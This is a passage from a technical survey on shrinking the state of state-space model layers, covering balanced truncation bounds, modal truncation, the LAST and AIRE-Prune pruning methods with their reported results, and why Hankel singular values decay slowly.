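In continuous time, the error equals the bound whenever all the removed HSVs share one value. *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound* (Reiter, Embree and Gugercin, 2020) gives a broader condition for systems with one input and one output. Each HSV in such a system has a sign, plus or minus, that can be determined from the balanced matrices, and the error equals the bound whenever all the removed HSVs have the same sign. The paper's example has HSVs of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with signs plus,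 plus, minus and minus. Removing the last two gives an error of exactly 0.22. Removing the last three gives an error strictly below the bound of 2.22, because their signs differ. When dozens of directions are removed from a trained layer, their HSVs will usually include both signs, so the bound will tend to overstate the error.

The error on constant input is a known weakness of balanced truncation. Al-Takrouri and Gajic describe a remedy called residualisation, which sets the removed coordinates to the values they would settle at if the kept coordinates and the input stayed constant, rather than to zero. The error bound is the same, and a constant input now gives the right output. For the two-mode system, the new multiplier is 0.888, D changes from 0 to 0.72, and the steady output is 12 again. The largest error now occurs on the fastest possible input, one that alternates between +1 and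 −1, where it reaches the full 1.24. This may be a good trade-off for images full of flat regions. In many-channel layers such as S5, however, residualisation generally produces a full D matrix, which implementations that allow only a diagonal D cannot represent.

### What the bound assumes

The guarantee is a theorem about a linear system, and it holds under these conditions:

- The system is stable, linear and the same at every step, which rules out Mamba. S4-style layers qualify, but Ezoe and Sato balance the continuous-time system and afterwards discretise it with the old step size, so their bound applies to the continuous-time system and doesn't automatically carry over to the recurrence that runs on the device.
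- The state starts at zero. If an engineer swaps in the truncated system halfway through a sequence, whatever the removed coordinates held at that moment disappears, and the bound doesn't count the loss.
- The error is an energy total, measured against the total energy of the input. An input of size 1 at each of Path-X's 16,384 steps has an energy norm of 128. With a bound of 0.1, the error's energy norm is at most 12.8. That would allow an error of 0.1 at every step, and as far as the bound is concerned it would also allow one error of 12.8 at the final step, in a single channel.
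- The coordinates are gone at every step, for good. The bound doesn't cover clearing a coordinate at one token only, or overwriting it with a value from another input.

The bound also holds for a finite sequence, such as the first thousand steps, since an output can't depend on later inputs. It may be looser than necessary there, because the Gramians include output that would arrive only after the sequence has ended. *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) uses Gramians summed over a fixed number of steps. Its error bound has extra terms for the time limit and assumes that the truncated system is stable.

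### Choosing how many coordinates to keep

The bound suggests choosing a tolerance and keeping the smallest number of states r for which twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values stays below it. The tolerance limits absolute error, so choosing it requires knowing how large an error the rest of the network can tolerate.

Work on trained layers has mostly set the cutoff by a share of the summed HSVs. Schwerdtner and colleagues give the example of keeping 99% of the sum in every layer, which can mean a different r in each. They can also fix the total number of coordinates for the whole model and search for the common share that meets that total. Chahine and colleagues discard at most a fraction τ of the sum, between 0.1% and 15% in their experiments, and leave a layer unchanged unless the cut would shrink it by more than 5%. Both groups call the sum "energy", although the energy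 that a unit-energy input can release is σ², not σ. The choice between them can change the cutoff, since in the two-mode example the first direction holds 90.6% of the sum and 98.9% of the sum of squares.

Schwerdtner and colleagues write that the share corresponds one-to-one to the error. This is true of the error bound within a single layer, but the same share can give different bounds in different layers. Keeping 99% of a sum of 5 gives a bound of 0.1, and keeping 99% of a sum of 500 gives a bound of 10.

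Even within one layer, a share doesn't determine the error relative to the signal. Take a slow mode with λ = 0.99 and weights of 1, and a faster one with λ = −0.5 and weights of 0.612. The HSVs are 50.25 and 0.50, so the first direction holds 99.0% of the sum and the rule keeps only that one. Once the outputs have settled, their sizes are:

| Input | Full layer | Truncated layer | Relative error |
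|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 100.25 | 99.99 | 0.3% |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 59% |

The absolute error is below the bound of 0.99 in both rows. But the slow mode accounts for nearly all of the HSV sum and barely responds to an alternating input. If the sequences that reach this layer mostly alternate, truncating by the 99% rule removes more than half of the layer's output. The 100-step delay is worse, because keeping 99 of its 100 equal HSVs satisfies the rule but leaves a worst-case error as large as the layer's whole gain.

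One can also fix r in advance. Ezoe and Sato did this with DSS layers, cutting 128 coordinates per channel to as few as 4. This fixes the size of the final model, but the error still depends on the HSVs. A variant from Chahine and colleagues removes a fixed 10% at a time during training, trains the model briefly, and restores the saved model if accuracy on held-out data falls. The accuracy check accounts for the gates and the real inputs, which the bound leaves out, but it can only detect damage that lowers accuracy on the held-out data.

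When HSVs are nearly equal, their individual directions are poorly determined. Whichever rule sets r, it therefore makes sense to move the cutoff to a nearby gap in the HSVs if there is one. Al-Takrouri and Gajic assume that σᵣ is much larger than σᵣ₊₁.

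## Why not delete the weakest diagonal modes instead?

Modal truncation deletes some modes of a trained S4D, S5 or LRU layer and leaves the others unchanged. It needs no Gramians or change of coordinates, and the layer stays diagonal. *Modal truncation*, an entry in the online model order reduction reference MOR Wiki, traces the method to a 1966 paper by Davison.

Deleting diagonal modes leaves the remaining multipliers unchanged, so a stable layer stays stable. The worst-case error from deleting one mode equals that mode's H-infinity norm. The error from deleting several modes is at most the sum of their norms. The University of Hamburg's *Lecture Notes "Model Reduction"* prove this in continuous time, and the same argument works for a discrete recurrence.

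Gwak and colleagues and *AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) both reject balanced truncation for SSMs because it destroys the diagonal form. Ezoe and Sato showed on DSS layers that one eigendecomposition after training restores that form, which weakens their objection. But modal truncation is simpler, and each surviving mode is one of the original modes, with its learned step size. Gwak and colleagues tested this on Speech Commands, where the model identifies which of 35 words is spoken in a one-second recording. They pruned 20% of an S5 model's modes and then ran it on audio at half the original sampling rate, rescaling the step sizes to match. Accuracy was 94.1%, against 94.3% for the unpruned model.

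### Two modes that nearly cancel

Suppose a layer has two modes, λ = 0.90 and λ = 0.89. Both have write weight 1, but their read weights are +1 and −1, so the output is the difference between two almost identical traces. After a pulse, the output is 0 at the first step, then 0.01, then 0.018, peaking at 0.037 on the tenth step before it fades. On a constant input of 1, the modes' contributions settle at 10 and −9.09, so the output settles at 0.91, which is also the layer's peak gain.

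Suppose we can afford only one state coordinate:

| What remains | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| The 0.90 mode | 9.09 |
| The 0.89 mode | 10 |
| Nothing | 0.91 |
| One balanced direction | 0.20 |

Deleting either mode does about ten times more damage than deleting both. Balanced truncation does much better. The two Gramians are

P = [5.263 5.025; 5.025 4.810], Q = [5.263 −5.025; −5.025 4.810]

and the eigenvalues of PQ are 0.3204 and 0.0128, so the HSVs are 0.566 and 0.113. Twice the smaller one is 0.226, which bounds the error of keeping one direction. The actual reduced system has a multiplier of 0.969, slower than either original mode, and its worst error is about 0.20. That is still 22% of the layer's peak gain, so the result is a rough copy, but it is at least a copy.

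The per-mode scores are correct here. The 0.90 mode has an H-infinity norm of 10, and deleting it causes an error of 10. But modal truncation offers only two systems of order one, and both have large errors. Much of the error comes from keeping the old weights. If we keep the 0.90 mode but reduce its read weight from 1 to 0.06, the worst error falls from 9.09 to about 0.36. Retraining after pruning could find that adjustment, but pruning alone leaves the weights unchanged.

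Such pairs can arise from ordinary systems. For example, in a two-stage chain, the input enters the first stage (multiplier 0.89) with weight 0.1, and the first stage feeds the second (multiplier 0.90) with weight 0.1. The chain's output is the same as the pair's, apart from a delay that depends on where one reads it. Writing the chain as separate modes divides 0.1 × 0.1 by the gap of 0.01 between the multipliers, which gives the weights of +1 and −1. With a gap of 0.001, they would be +10 and −10. More generally, according to the University of Hamburg notes, the modes can have large weights even if the original B and C are moderate when the eigenvectors of A are badly conditioned. The HiPPO matrix behind S4 is an extreme case of bad conditioning.

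In a larger layer, a ranking by mode would usually keep both members of the pair, because both score highly. This preserves the output but wastes state on the pair. If the layer also has a third mode with λ = 0.5 and weights of 1, that mode's norm is 2, so a pruner deletes it first and causes an error of 2. Deleting the whole pair instead would cause an error of only 0.91 and remove two coordinates rather than one. The large errors appear if the cutoff keeps one member of the pair and deletes the other. Neither Gwak and colleagues nor Padhy and colleagues measured how common such pairs are in trained layers.

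Interaction matters much less when modes oscillate at different frequencies. For example, a constant input mainly excites a mode with λ = 0.9 and weights of 1, while an alternating input mainly excites a mode with λ = −0.9 and weights of 0.3. The HSVs of the two-mode system are 5.269 and 0.468, close to the 5.263 and 0.474 of the modes taken separately, so balancing gains almost nothing over deleting the weaker mode.

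### Three scores for one mode

Early modal truncation usually kept the slowest modes, whatever their input and output weights. *A Metric for Modal Truncation in Model Reduction Problems Part 1* (2014) describes the lack of reliable ways to identify the dominant modes as the approach's main restriction. Benner and Feng (2015), in *Model Reduction for Dynamical Systems*, warn that eigenvalues carry only limited information about a system. Eigenvalues don't show how strongly the input drives a mode or how strongly the mode affects the output, so a usable score has to include the weights.

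Three formulas do, and they differ only in how they treat |λ|. Writing |bc| for the product of the write and read weights' lengths, they are:

- peak gain, |bc|/(1 − |λ|), the mode's H-infinity norm;
- pulse response, |bc|/√(1 − |λ|²), its H2 norm;
- isolated HSV, |bc|/(1 − |λ|²), the HSV the mode would have if it were the whole layer.

For fixed weights, moving |λ| from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the peak gain by 100, the isolated HSV by 95 and the pulse response by just under 10. So the choice of score matters most when a layer has both fast modes with large weights and slow modes with small ones. These three modes are an example:

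| Mode | \|λ\| | \|bc\| | Peak gain | Pulse response | Isolated HSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Slow | 0.99 | 0.018 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The fast mode has the lowest peak gain, the slow mode the lowest pulse response, and the medium mode the lowest isolated HSV, so the choice of score determines which mode is deleted first. Peak gain and isolated HSV differ only by the factor 1 + |λ|, so they can rank two modes differently only if the modes have similar scores. Ranking by pulse response can reverse the order even when those scores are far apart.

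Peak gain suits long stretches of signal at a mode's frequency, and pulse response suits independent random noise. None of the three formulas uses information about the inputs the layer actually receives.

All three scores ignore interaction between modes, as do scores based only on the size of the weights. Despite its name, the isolated HSV generally isn't one of the layer's HSVs, which include interaction through the off-diagonal entries of P and Q. For the cancelling pair, the isolated values are 5.26 and 4.81, nearly ten times the larger of the true HSVs.

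### LAST: ranking modes by peak gain

In 2024 Gwak and colleagues turned the first of these scores into a pruning method for whole networks, Layer-Adaptive State Pruning (LAST). They square each mode's peak gain, which leaves the order within a layer unchanged:

s = |b|²|c|²/(1 − |λ|)²

Modes in different layers are harder to compare, because one layer may amplify its input far more than another and a later normalisation step may undo the difference. LAST therefore divides each mode's s by the sum of that s and all the larger ones in the same layer. Gwak and colleagues call this step energy normalisation and derive it from a bound on the error at the model's output.

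Suppose layer A has modes with peak gains of 10, 2 and 1, and layer B has modes with peak gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Ranking modes by raw score would delete all of layer B before any of layer A. Normalisation always gives the strongest mode in a layer a score of 1. The scores become 1, 0.038 and 0.010 in layer A, and 1, 0.39 and 0.18 in layer B, so the two weak modes of layer A are deleted first.

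The normalisation also ignores interaction between modes. In the derivation, the divisor is the squared peak gain of the whole remaining layer, but LAST uses the sum of the squared gains of that layer's modes. For the cancelling pair, this sum is 183, while the squared peak gain of the whole layer is 0.83.

The derivation also contains a mistake. Gwak and colleagues cite the triangle inequality to bound the squared error from deleting several modes by the sum of their squared peak gains, but that inequality applies to the norms before squaring. For example, modes with λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 and weights of 1 have peak gains of 10 and 2, so the published bound on the squared error is 100 + 4 = 104. On a long constant input, the two modes together contribute 12, so deleting both gives a squared error of 144. The bound in the Hamburg notes, which adds the gains before squaring, is also 144. The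 mistake doesn't change the ranking, but deleting many modes that act in the same direction can cause a larger error than the published bound allows.

### What happened when LAST pruned trained models

Gwak and colleagues trained S5 models three times on each of ten tasks (the six in Long Range Arena, Speech Commands and three smaller image tests). They pruned each model in one step and measured its accuracy without retraining. For comparison, they also tested two simpler methods that use the same squared peak gains. The "uniform" method deletes the same share of modes from every layer, and the "global" method ranks modes across all layers by their raw scores.

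| Task (S5) | Modes pruned | Unpruned | Uniform | Global | LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 88.9% | 82.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Retrieval | 50% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| Image | 30% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Pathfinder | 30% | 95.2% | 71.4% | 57.2% | 94.5% |
| Path-X | 30% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 69.2% | 98.0% |
| Permuted MNIST | 30% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 98.1% |

Over all ten tasks, LAST removed 33% of the modes on average and lost 0.52 percentage points of accuracy. At the same pruning ratios, the uniform method lost 4.32 points and the global method lost 7.51. The average includes ListOps, where S5 has only 16 state coordinates per layer and LAST could not prune any modes without a large loss of accuracy.

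These averages somewhat overstate LAST's advantage. For each task, Gwak and colleagues chose the largest pruning ratio at which LAST lost less than one point, then tested the other methods at that ratio. This guaranteed a small loss for LAST but not for the others. The advantage also comes from a few tasks. On Text, Retrieval and Image, the global method was slightly better than LAST. Its accuracy collapsed on Pathfinder and Path-X, and on Path-X it varied by about 20 points between training runs.

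The scores on Path-X explain the collapse. Layers 5 and 6 of the S5 model had low peak gains overall, so the global ranking pruned them too heavily once the pruning target reached 40%. LAST instead deleted many modes from layer 1, which had a few strong modes and many weak ones.

Scores based on weight size did far worse than any of these. Gwak and colleagues tried three that multiply |λ|, |b| and |c|, and average losses on the same ten tasks were between 17.5 and 22.0 points, compared with 29.5 for deleting modes at random. Most of the gap is probably due to how these scores treat |λ|. Going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.99 doubles a score proportional to |λ| but multiplies the peak gain by 50. Pruning by magnitude therefore readily deletes slow modes with small weights, which carry information over long distances.

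LAST tends to delete modes that decay fast or oscillate fast. The first tendency follows directly from the formula. The second comes from the conversion from continuous to discrete time, since the magnitude |λ| doesn't depend on how fast a mode rotates. In the conversion that Gwak and colleagues use, the discrete write weight is at most twice the continuous one divided by the size of the continuous rate, so a mode with a frequency of 1,000 has its write weight cut to at most 0.2% of the learned value. Gwak and colleagues found frequencies above 1,000 in trained models and suggest that training might avoid them. Schwerdtner and colleagues also intervene during training, but on the HSVs.

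S4D was less compressible. Over eight tasks, LAST removed an average of 25% of S4D's modes and lost 0.32 points, only slightly less than the uniform method's 0.39, while the global method lost 1.16. Models for the Text task could again be pruned the most, from 64 coordinates per channel to 13 with a loss of under half a point. Gwak and colleagues suggest that S4D is harder to prune because each mode serves one channel and has a specific role.

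They also built smaller S5 models from the surviving modes, instead of only setting the deleted ones to zero. Inference ran 1.6 times as fast on Text with 60% of the modes removed, and 1.3 times as fast on Path-X with 30% removed.

### AIRE-Prune: ranking modes by pulse energy

Padhy and colleagues keep LAST's procedure and change the score. Their objection to peak gain is that it describes a worst case that real inputs may rarely produce. AIRE-Prune (the name stands for asymptotic impulse-response energy) uses the total energy a mode contributes after a single pulse, which is the square of its H2 norm. Like the entries of the Gramians, it is a geometric series:

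E = |b|²|c|²(1 + |λ|² + |λ|⁴ + …) = |b|²|c|²/(1 − |λ|²)

As in LAST, each layer's modes are sorted by E in descending order, and each mode's score is its E divided by the sum of that E and all the larger ones in the layer. A single threshold then applies to the whole network. To keep 40% of the modes, for example, the threshold is set at the score that 40% of all modes reach. Scores never rise down a layer's list, so each layer keeps its strongest modes.

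The two methods' scores differ only in that LAST's squared gain is (1 + |λ|)/(1 − |λ|) times E. This factor is 3 at |λ| = 0.5 and 199 at |λ| = 0.99, so AIRE-Prune gives slow modes a much smaller advantage than LAST does.

Padhy and colleagues approximate a layer's energy by the sum of its modes' energies, but the exact total also includes a cross term for every pair of modes. For the 0.9 and 0.5 modes with weights of 1, the energies are 5.26 and 1.33, but the exact total is 10.23 because the modes reinforce each other. For the cancelling pair, the energies add up to 10.07, but the exact total is 0.023. The cross terms vanish if the modes read from or write to perpendicular combinations of channels, which is possible in S5. In S4D, each small system has one input and one output, so only differences in frequency or phase can keep the cross terms small.

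The reported results on S5, again without retraining, are much stronger than LAST's:

| Task (S5) | LAST: modes pruned | LAST: points lost | AIRE-Prune: modes pruned | AIRE-Prune: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 0% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.00 |
| Text | 60% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Retrieval | 50% | 0.78 | 50% | 1.09 |
| Image | 30% | 0.96 | 65% | 0.00 |
| Pathfinder | 30% | 0.70 | 80% | 0.00 |
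| Path-X | 30% | 0.46 | 70% | 0.00 |
| Speech Commands | 20% | 0.12 | 45% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the six Long Range Arena tasks, AIRE-Prune removed 60.8% of the modes and lost 0.29 points. Padhy and colleagues compare this with LAST's averages over ten tasks, 33% and 0.52 points. Using the same six tasks for LAST barely changes the comparison, since its averages there are 33.3% and 0.54 points.

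The zeros in the last column are harder to accept. On four tasks, the accuracy after pruning matches the unpruned accuracy to two decimal places. Padhy and colleagues took the unpruned figures from Gwak and colleagues, who averaged them over three training runs. Deleting 80% of a model's modes would normally change a few answers, even if it did no harm overall. Padhy and colleagues don't explain the match or report the variation between runs. Until someone reproduces these four results, the size of AIRE-Prune's advantage is uncertain.

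In the table, AIRE-Prune and LAST pruned the same share only on Retrieval, where LAST did slightly better. But when Padhy and colleagues plot accuracy against the share pruned, AIRE-Prune stays near full accuracy for longer and then drops abruptly, while the other methods decline gradually. They take the abrupt drop as evidence that AIRE-Prune's score separates important modes from unimportant ones.

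On S4D, Padhy and colleagues report pruning 90% of the modes on Text and 40% on Image, losing less than one point on each. Gwak and colleagues had been unable to prune S4D on Image because their scores were too small to distinguish in floating point. A mode's energy is never larger than its squared peak gain, so the new score should have run into the same problem even sooner, and the obstacle was probably in the implementation. Padhy and colleagues also tried the method on Mamba, although a mode has no fixed energy there because its multiplier changes with every token.

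Physically removing the deleted modes made the S5 models run 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast and cut their parameters by 19% to 65%. Padhy and colleagues write that AIRE-Prune can delete whole layers at high pruning ratios. But their formula gives the strongest mode in each layer a score of almost exactly 1, so pruning should stop at a layer's last mode or conjugate pair unless the layer's energies are close to zero.

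They also offer a worst-case error bound for a pruned layer, calculated from the energies. This bound is never tighter than the sum of peak gains that LAST uses, though they argue that it can be. Their derivation starts from that sum and only replaces it with something equal or larger. For the 0.9 and 0.5 modes, the peak gains add up to 12, which is the exact error of deleting both, and the energy-based bound is 15.0.

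## How much state can be removed from an ordinarily trained model?

Balanced truncation does little damage when the discarded HSVs are small, but nothing in ordinary training makes them small. In an early test in 2024, Ezoe and Sato trained DSS classifiers with 16 channels per layer on three Long Range Arena tasks, then used balanced truncation to cut every channel's state to the same size. They measured the smaller models' accuracy before and after retraining them.

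| Task | Coordinates per channel | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 128 (uncut) | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Text | 64 | 50.1% | 83.8% |
| Text | 8 | 50.4% | 84.1% |
| Text | 4 | 50.1% | 83.8% |
| ListOps | 64 (uncut) | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| ListOps | 32 | 36.1% | 52.1% |
| ListOps | 16 | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Retrieval | 64 (uncut) | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Retrieval | 32 | 58.1% | 83.0% |
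| Retrieval | 4 | 50.6% | 83.1% |

Truncation alone preserved very little accuracy. Halving the state reduced accuracy to chance on Text and to eight points above chance on Retrieval. On ListOps, where chance is 10%, the model kept much of its accuracy at half the state but lost nearly all of it at a quarter. An unstable channel could have invalidated the Text result, because that model used a variant of DSS that doesn't force its modes to be stable, and the Gramians exist only for stable systems. But a Text model in the DSS variant that enforces stability also fell to chance when Ezoe and Sato cut it from 16 coordinates to 8.

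Every model recovered its accuracy after retraining. On Text, the reduced models ended two to four points above models of the same size that Ezoe and Sato had trained from scratch. This comparison favors the reduced models, because they had two rounds of training and everything outside their recurrences started from trained weights. The uncut rows are a fairer control because they isolate the effect of a second round of training. Compared with the uncut models, the best reduced model scored 0.5 points higher on Text, 0.9 higher on ListOps and 0.3 lower on Retrieval.

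So a model with a thirty-second of the state can do the Text task about as well, but the experiment doesn't show that balanced truncation was responsible for this. Testing that would also require putting a small, freshly initialised recurrence among the trained weights and retraining the result. Ezoe and Sato did find that a better original model led to a better reduced model at every size, but they compared only two originals, with accuracies of 82.2% and 81.0%.

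### A sudden drop in accuracy

Schwerdtner and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation, and looked for a way to avoid it. As a baseline, they trained S5-style models in the ordinary way and truncated them without retraining. They chose each layer's new size so that every layer kept the same fraction of the sum of its Hankel singular values.

| Task | Chance | 60% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
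|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (sequential CIFAR in greyscale) | 10% | 71.3% | 42.0% | 21.1% | 9.8% |
| Sequential MNIST | 10% | 91.3% | 13.4% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Text | 50% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Pathfinder | 50% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Path-X | 50% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The MNIST model started with 128 coordinates per layer. Raising the share removed from 60% to 70% reduces the average number left per layer from 51 to 38 and lowers accuracy by 78 points. On Text, the mode pruning of Gwak and colleagues did much better, with 88.5% accuracy at 60% removed, although they had trained a different model that read each review in both directions.

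Schwerdtner and colleagues attribute the losses to slowly decaying HSVs. Ezoe and Sato had found the same in their 128-coordinate Text model, where few HSVs were clearly small. Two imaginary layers with 128 HSVs each illustrate why the rate of decay matters. In one, each HSV is 1% smaller than the one before, and in the other, each is 10% smaller.

| Coordinates kept | Share of HSV sum discarded, 1% decay | Share discarded, 10% decay |
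|---|---|---|
| 51 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 38 | 56% | 1.8% |

The sum of the discarded HSVs gives only an upper bound on the error, but the lower bound, the first discarded HSV, is also high here. With 38 coordinates kept in the slowly decaying layer, it is 68% of the largest HSV. A better linear reduction method therefore wouldn't make the error small for every input, though it could reduce the error on the inputs the layer actually receives.

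Slow decay explains the large errors but not the sudden drop in accuracy. In the imaginary layer, the discarded share rises only from 45% to 56% over the range where MNIST accuracy collapses. The sudden drop probably comes from the rest of the network, where gates and a final choice among ten digits can turn a moderately larger error into a wrong answer.

### A model that kept its accuracy

An ordinarily trained model can also lose most of its state without harm. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, trained a four-layer relative of S5 on Text. Its nonlinearity is unusual: each layer outputs a linear function of its state plus a quadratic one, in place of S5's gate. The full model had 128 coordinates per layer and an accuracy of 86.7%. Balanced truncation, with Gramians summed over the 4,096 steps of the input, gave these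 results without retraining:

| Coordinates kept in layers 1 to 4 | State removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 48, 36, 12 | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| 64, 32, 24, 8 | 75% | 86.3% |
| 32, 16, 12, 4 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 87.5% | 76.2% |

The first of these cuts reduced the model from 207,490 parameters to 83,650. The last two rows have the same total state, but giving more of it to the early layers gained six points.

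Sakamoto and Sato also tried H2-optimal reduction, which adjusts all the multipliers and weights of a smaller system to minimise the energy of the difference between its impulse response and the original's. (A quadratic output adds a second response to match.) For a linear layer, the output error at any single step is at most this H2 error times the input's energy norm. A small H2 error therefore limits a sudden error at the last step more directly than the worst-case gain does.

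The two methods can give almost the same system. In the two-mode example with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5, the best one-coordinate system has a multiplier of about 0.84 and an H2 error of 0.502, while balanced truncation gives 0.847 and 0.506. Similarly, in the Text experiment, Sakamoto and Sato's search started from the truncated systems and changed accuracy by only 0.01 points in the two largest models. At 32, 16, 12 and 4 coordinates, it lowered its target error, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.4%. The allocation of state between layers mattered far more than the choice of method.

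The search can also stop at a local optimum, so it needs a good starting point. An existing H2 method that Sakamoto and Sato tested returned an unstable system at 32, 16, 12 and 4 coordinates. Balanced truncation is also not guaranteed to return a stable system when the Gramians cover only a limited time. Sakamoto and Sato's algorithm keeps the system stable by shrinking any step that would move a multiplier outside the unit circle, but they warn that the optimisation may require a lot of computation for networks with more general nonlinearities.

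This model survived a cut that lowered the Text model of Schwerdtner and colleagues to about 71% accuracy. The two models differ in architecture, initial size and how the cuts were spread over the layers, and no experiment has separated these possible causes. One clue is that the relative error in Sakamoto and Sato's objective fell from 0.31 to 0.002 as the total state kept rose from 64 to 192 coordinates. An error this small is only possible if the discarded directions contributed very little, at least in the early layers, which the objective weights most heavily. Ordinary training evidently doesn't always leave a slowly decaying spectrum.

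### What makes Hankel singular values decay slowly?

Slow modes help to flatten the spectrum, but only if they respond to different frequencies. Three pairs of modes, all with write and read weights of 1, illustrate this:

| Multipliers | HSVs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 2.13 and 0.53 | 4 |
| 0.99 and −0.99 | 50.8 and 49.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 73.6 and 1.9 | 38 |

The modes in the second row hardly overlap, so the layer needs both. In the third row, the modes hold nearly the same weighted total of the past, and one balanced direction captures most of it. The overlap depends on how slowly the modes decay compared with the gaps between their frequencies. Reducing the step size Δ slows the decay of all the modes but shrinks those gaps by the same factor, so in continuous time the HSVs are unchanged.

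A layer can have slow, well-separated modes before training starts. In the HiPPO-based initialisation that Ezoe and Sato used, every mode has a continuous decay rate of −1/2 and its own frequency. In *HOPE for a Robust Parameterization of Long-memory State Space Models*, Yu, Mahoney and Erichson (2024) measured the effect of initialisation on S4D models trained on sequential CIFAR. Each model contained 512 separate systems with 64 coordinates. They divided every HSV by the largest one in its system and counted the ratios above 0.01.

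With the HiPPO initialisation, about 88% of the Hankel singular values were still above that threshold after ten epochs of training. A second initialisation also began with slow decay, but training reduced the share to 28%, and the model did worse than when Yu and colleagues froze its recurrences and trained only the other weights. A third initialisation had fast decay from the start, and the model did poorly whether its recurrences were trained or frozen.

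Yu and colleagues conclude that fast HSV decay is a defect, because a layer with few sizeable HSVs can't distinguish enough different inputs. They also prove that a random diagonal layer should be expected to have this defect. If the multipliers are spread evenly over the unit disc and the weights are random, the number of HSVs above a fixed relative threshold grows only about as fast as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training can also easily destroy a flat spectrum, because slow modes are sensitive to small changes in their decay rates. For fixed weights, if a mode decays half as fast, the same small change to its decay rate can change the layer's response four times as much.

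The proposed remedy, HOPE, stores the first n values of the impulse response as trainable parameters instead of multipliers and weights. With random values, the number of sizeable HSVs grows almost in proportion to n, and this number stayed high during training on sequential CIFAR. HOPE averaged 87.9% on Long Range Arena, against 84.9% for S4D. This result supports the design, but it is weaker evidence that the slow decay of the HSVs caused the improvement, because HOPE also changes how long the layer retains information and how stably it trains.

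The task also matters, though a long memory doesn't by itself require a flat spectrum. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) studied forecasting tasks in which the influence of an input from j steps ago falls as a power of j, much more slowly than in any single mode. The error of the best linear system with r coordinates shrinks roughly like exp(−√r), up to constants in the exponent, so doubling the number of correct digits takes about four times as much state. Although this is slower than exponential decay, it is still fast enough that many directions contribute almost nothing.

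A smoothly fading summary of a long past can fit in a few coordinates, but exact recall can't. If the influence falls as 1/j², the top-left 3-by-3 corner of the Hankel matrix has singular values of 1.08, 0.069 and 0.002, and the full matrix has slightly larger ones. The layer that repeats its input from 100 steps earlier had 100 equal HSVs.

Song also shows that adding coordinates can't make up for modes that fade too fast. In one experiment, diagonal SSMs with a fixed limit on |λ| were trained on synthetic targets. The widest model left about 0.0007% of the variance unexplained for a target that decayed at the limit, but 4.5% for one that decayed exponentially at a slower rate. Extra width didn't reduce the 4.5% error, even though a single sufficiently slow mode could have reproduced that target. The experiment distinguishes how long a layer must remember from how many numbers it must keep,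 but it doesn't show what memory Text or Path-X requires.

### Does slow decay mean that the model uses every direction?

Slow HSV decay alone can't show that training made a direction useful. HOPE's random layers and HiPPO layers both have slowly decaying HSVs before training. In Ezoe and Sato's Text model, the HSVs were almost identical across the 16 channels. This would be expected if the channels had largely kept the spectrum of their shared initialisation, and more surprising if training had given each channel its own use for 128 directions.

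The ordinary training objective has no term that removes directions the task doesn't need. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that the optimiser can distribute the HSVs in any way that suits the loss. With 80% of the state removed, the same architecture scored 81.4% on Image when trained with a penalty on the sum of its HSVs, and 21.1% when trained without it. Ezoe and Sato's models trained from scratch suggest the same for Text. In the variant of DSS that enforces stability, models with 4 coordinates per channel scored 80.4% and those with 128 scored 80.0%, so the larger model's extra directions were evidently not necessary for the task.

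Directions left over from initialisation may still be necessary for that particular model, so they aren't automatically safe to delete. When Yu and colleagues froze the recurrences, the other weights had to work with whatever state the initial recurrences produced, and with the second initialisation the model performed better than when the recurrence was trained too. So a direction that training never shaped can still supply features that later weights depend on, which is consistent with the collapse after truncation.

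The collapse may instead occur because truncation gives the later layers activations unlike those they were trained on, even if those activations still contain the information required for the task. Ezoe and Sato's retraining can't distinguish these explanations, because it updated the reduced recurrences together with everything else. A more informative experiment would freeze the truncated recurrences and retrain only the weights around them. If accuracy returned, the deleted directions held no information necessary for the task.

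## Can training make a model easier to truncate?

One way to train a model that needs less state is to add a term to the loss that penalises sizeable Hankel singular values. Another is to reduce the state early in training and let the rest of the network adapt to the smaller state. Both have had some success on linear time-invariant (LTI) models, but researchers disagree about which works better.

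### Two penalties and an aircraft

Engineers who design controllers want models with few states, but a deep LRU network usually has far too many. To make such networks easier to truncate, Forgione and colleagues tested two penalties in 2024, each multiplied by 0.01 and added to the training loss.

The modal ℓ1 penalty is the sum of |λ| over all modes in all layers. It pushes the multipliers λ towards zero, on the theory that fast modes usually describe secondary effects. It takes almost no computation because the multipliers are already on the diagonal of A, but it ignores the write and read weights.

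The Hankel nuclear norm penalty is the sum of the HSVs over all layers. It is the usual substitute for penalising the number of nonzero HSVs, which would be ideal but has no useful gradient because the number changes in jumps. To see why the sum works, suppose the task alone would set three HSVs to 5, 1 and 0.05, and the loss grows as half the squared distance from those values. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the HSVs moves them to 4.9, 0.9 and exactly 0. Adding 0.1 times the sum of their squares moves them to 4.17, 0.83 and 0.042, so none of them reaches zero. The sum of squares would take less computation, since it is the trace of PQ and needs no eigenvalues, but Forgione and colleagues point out that penalising it doesn't produce zeros.

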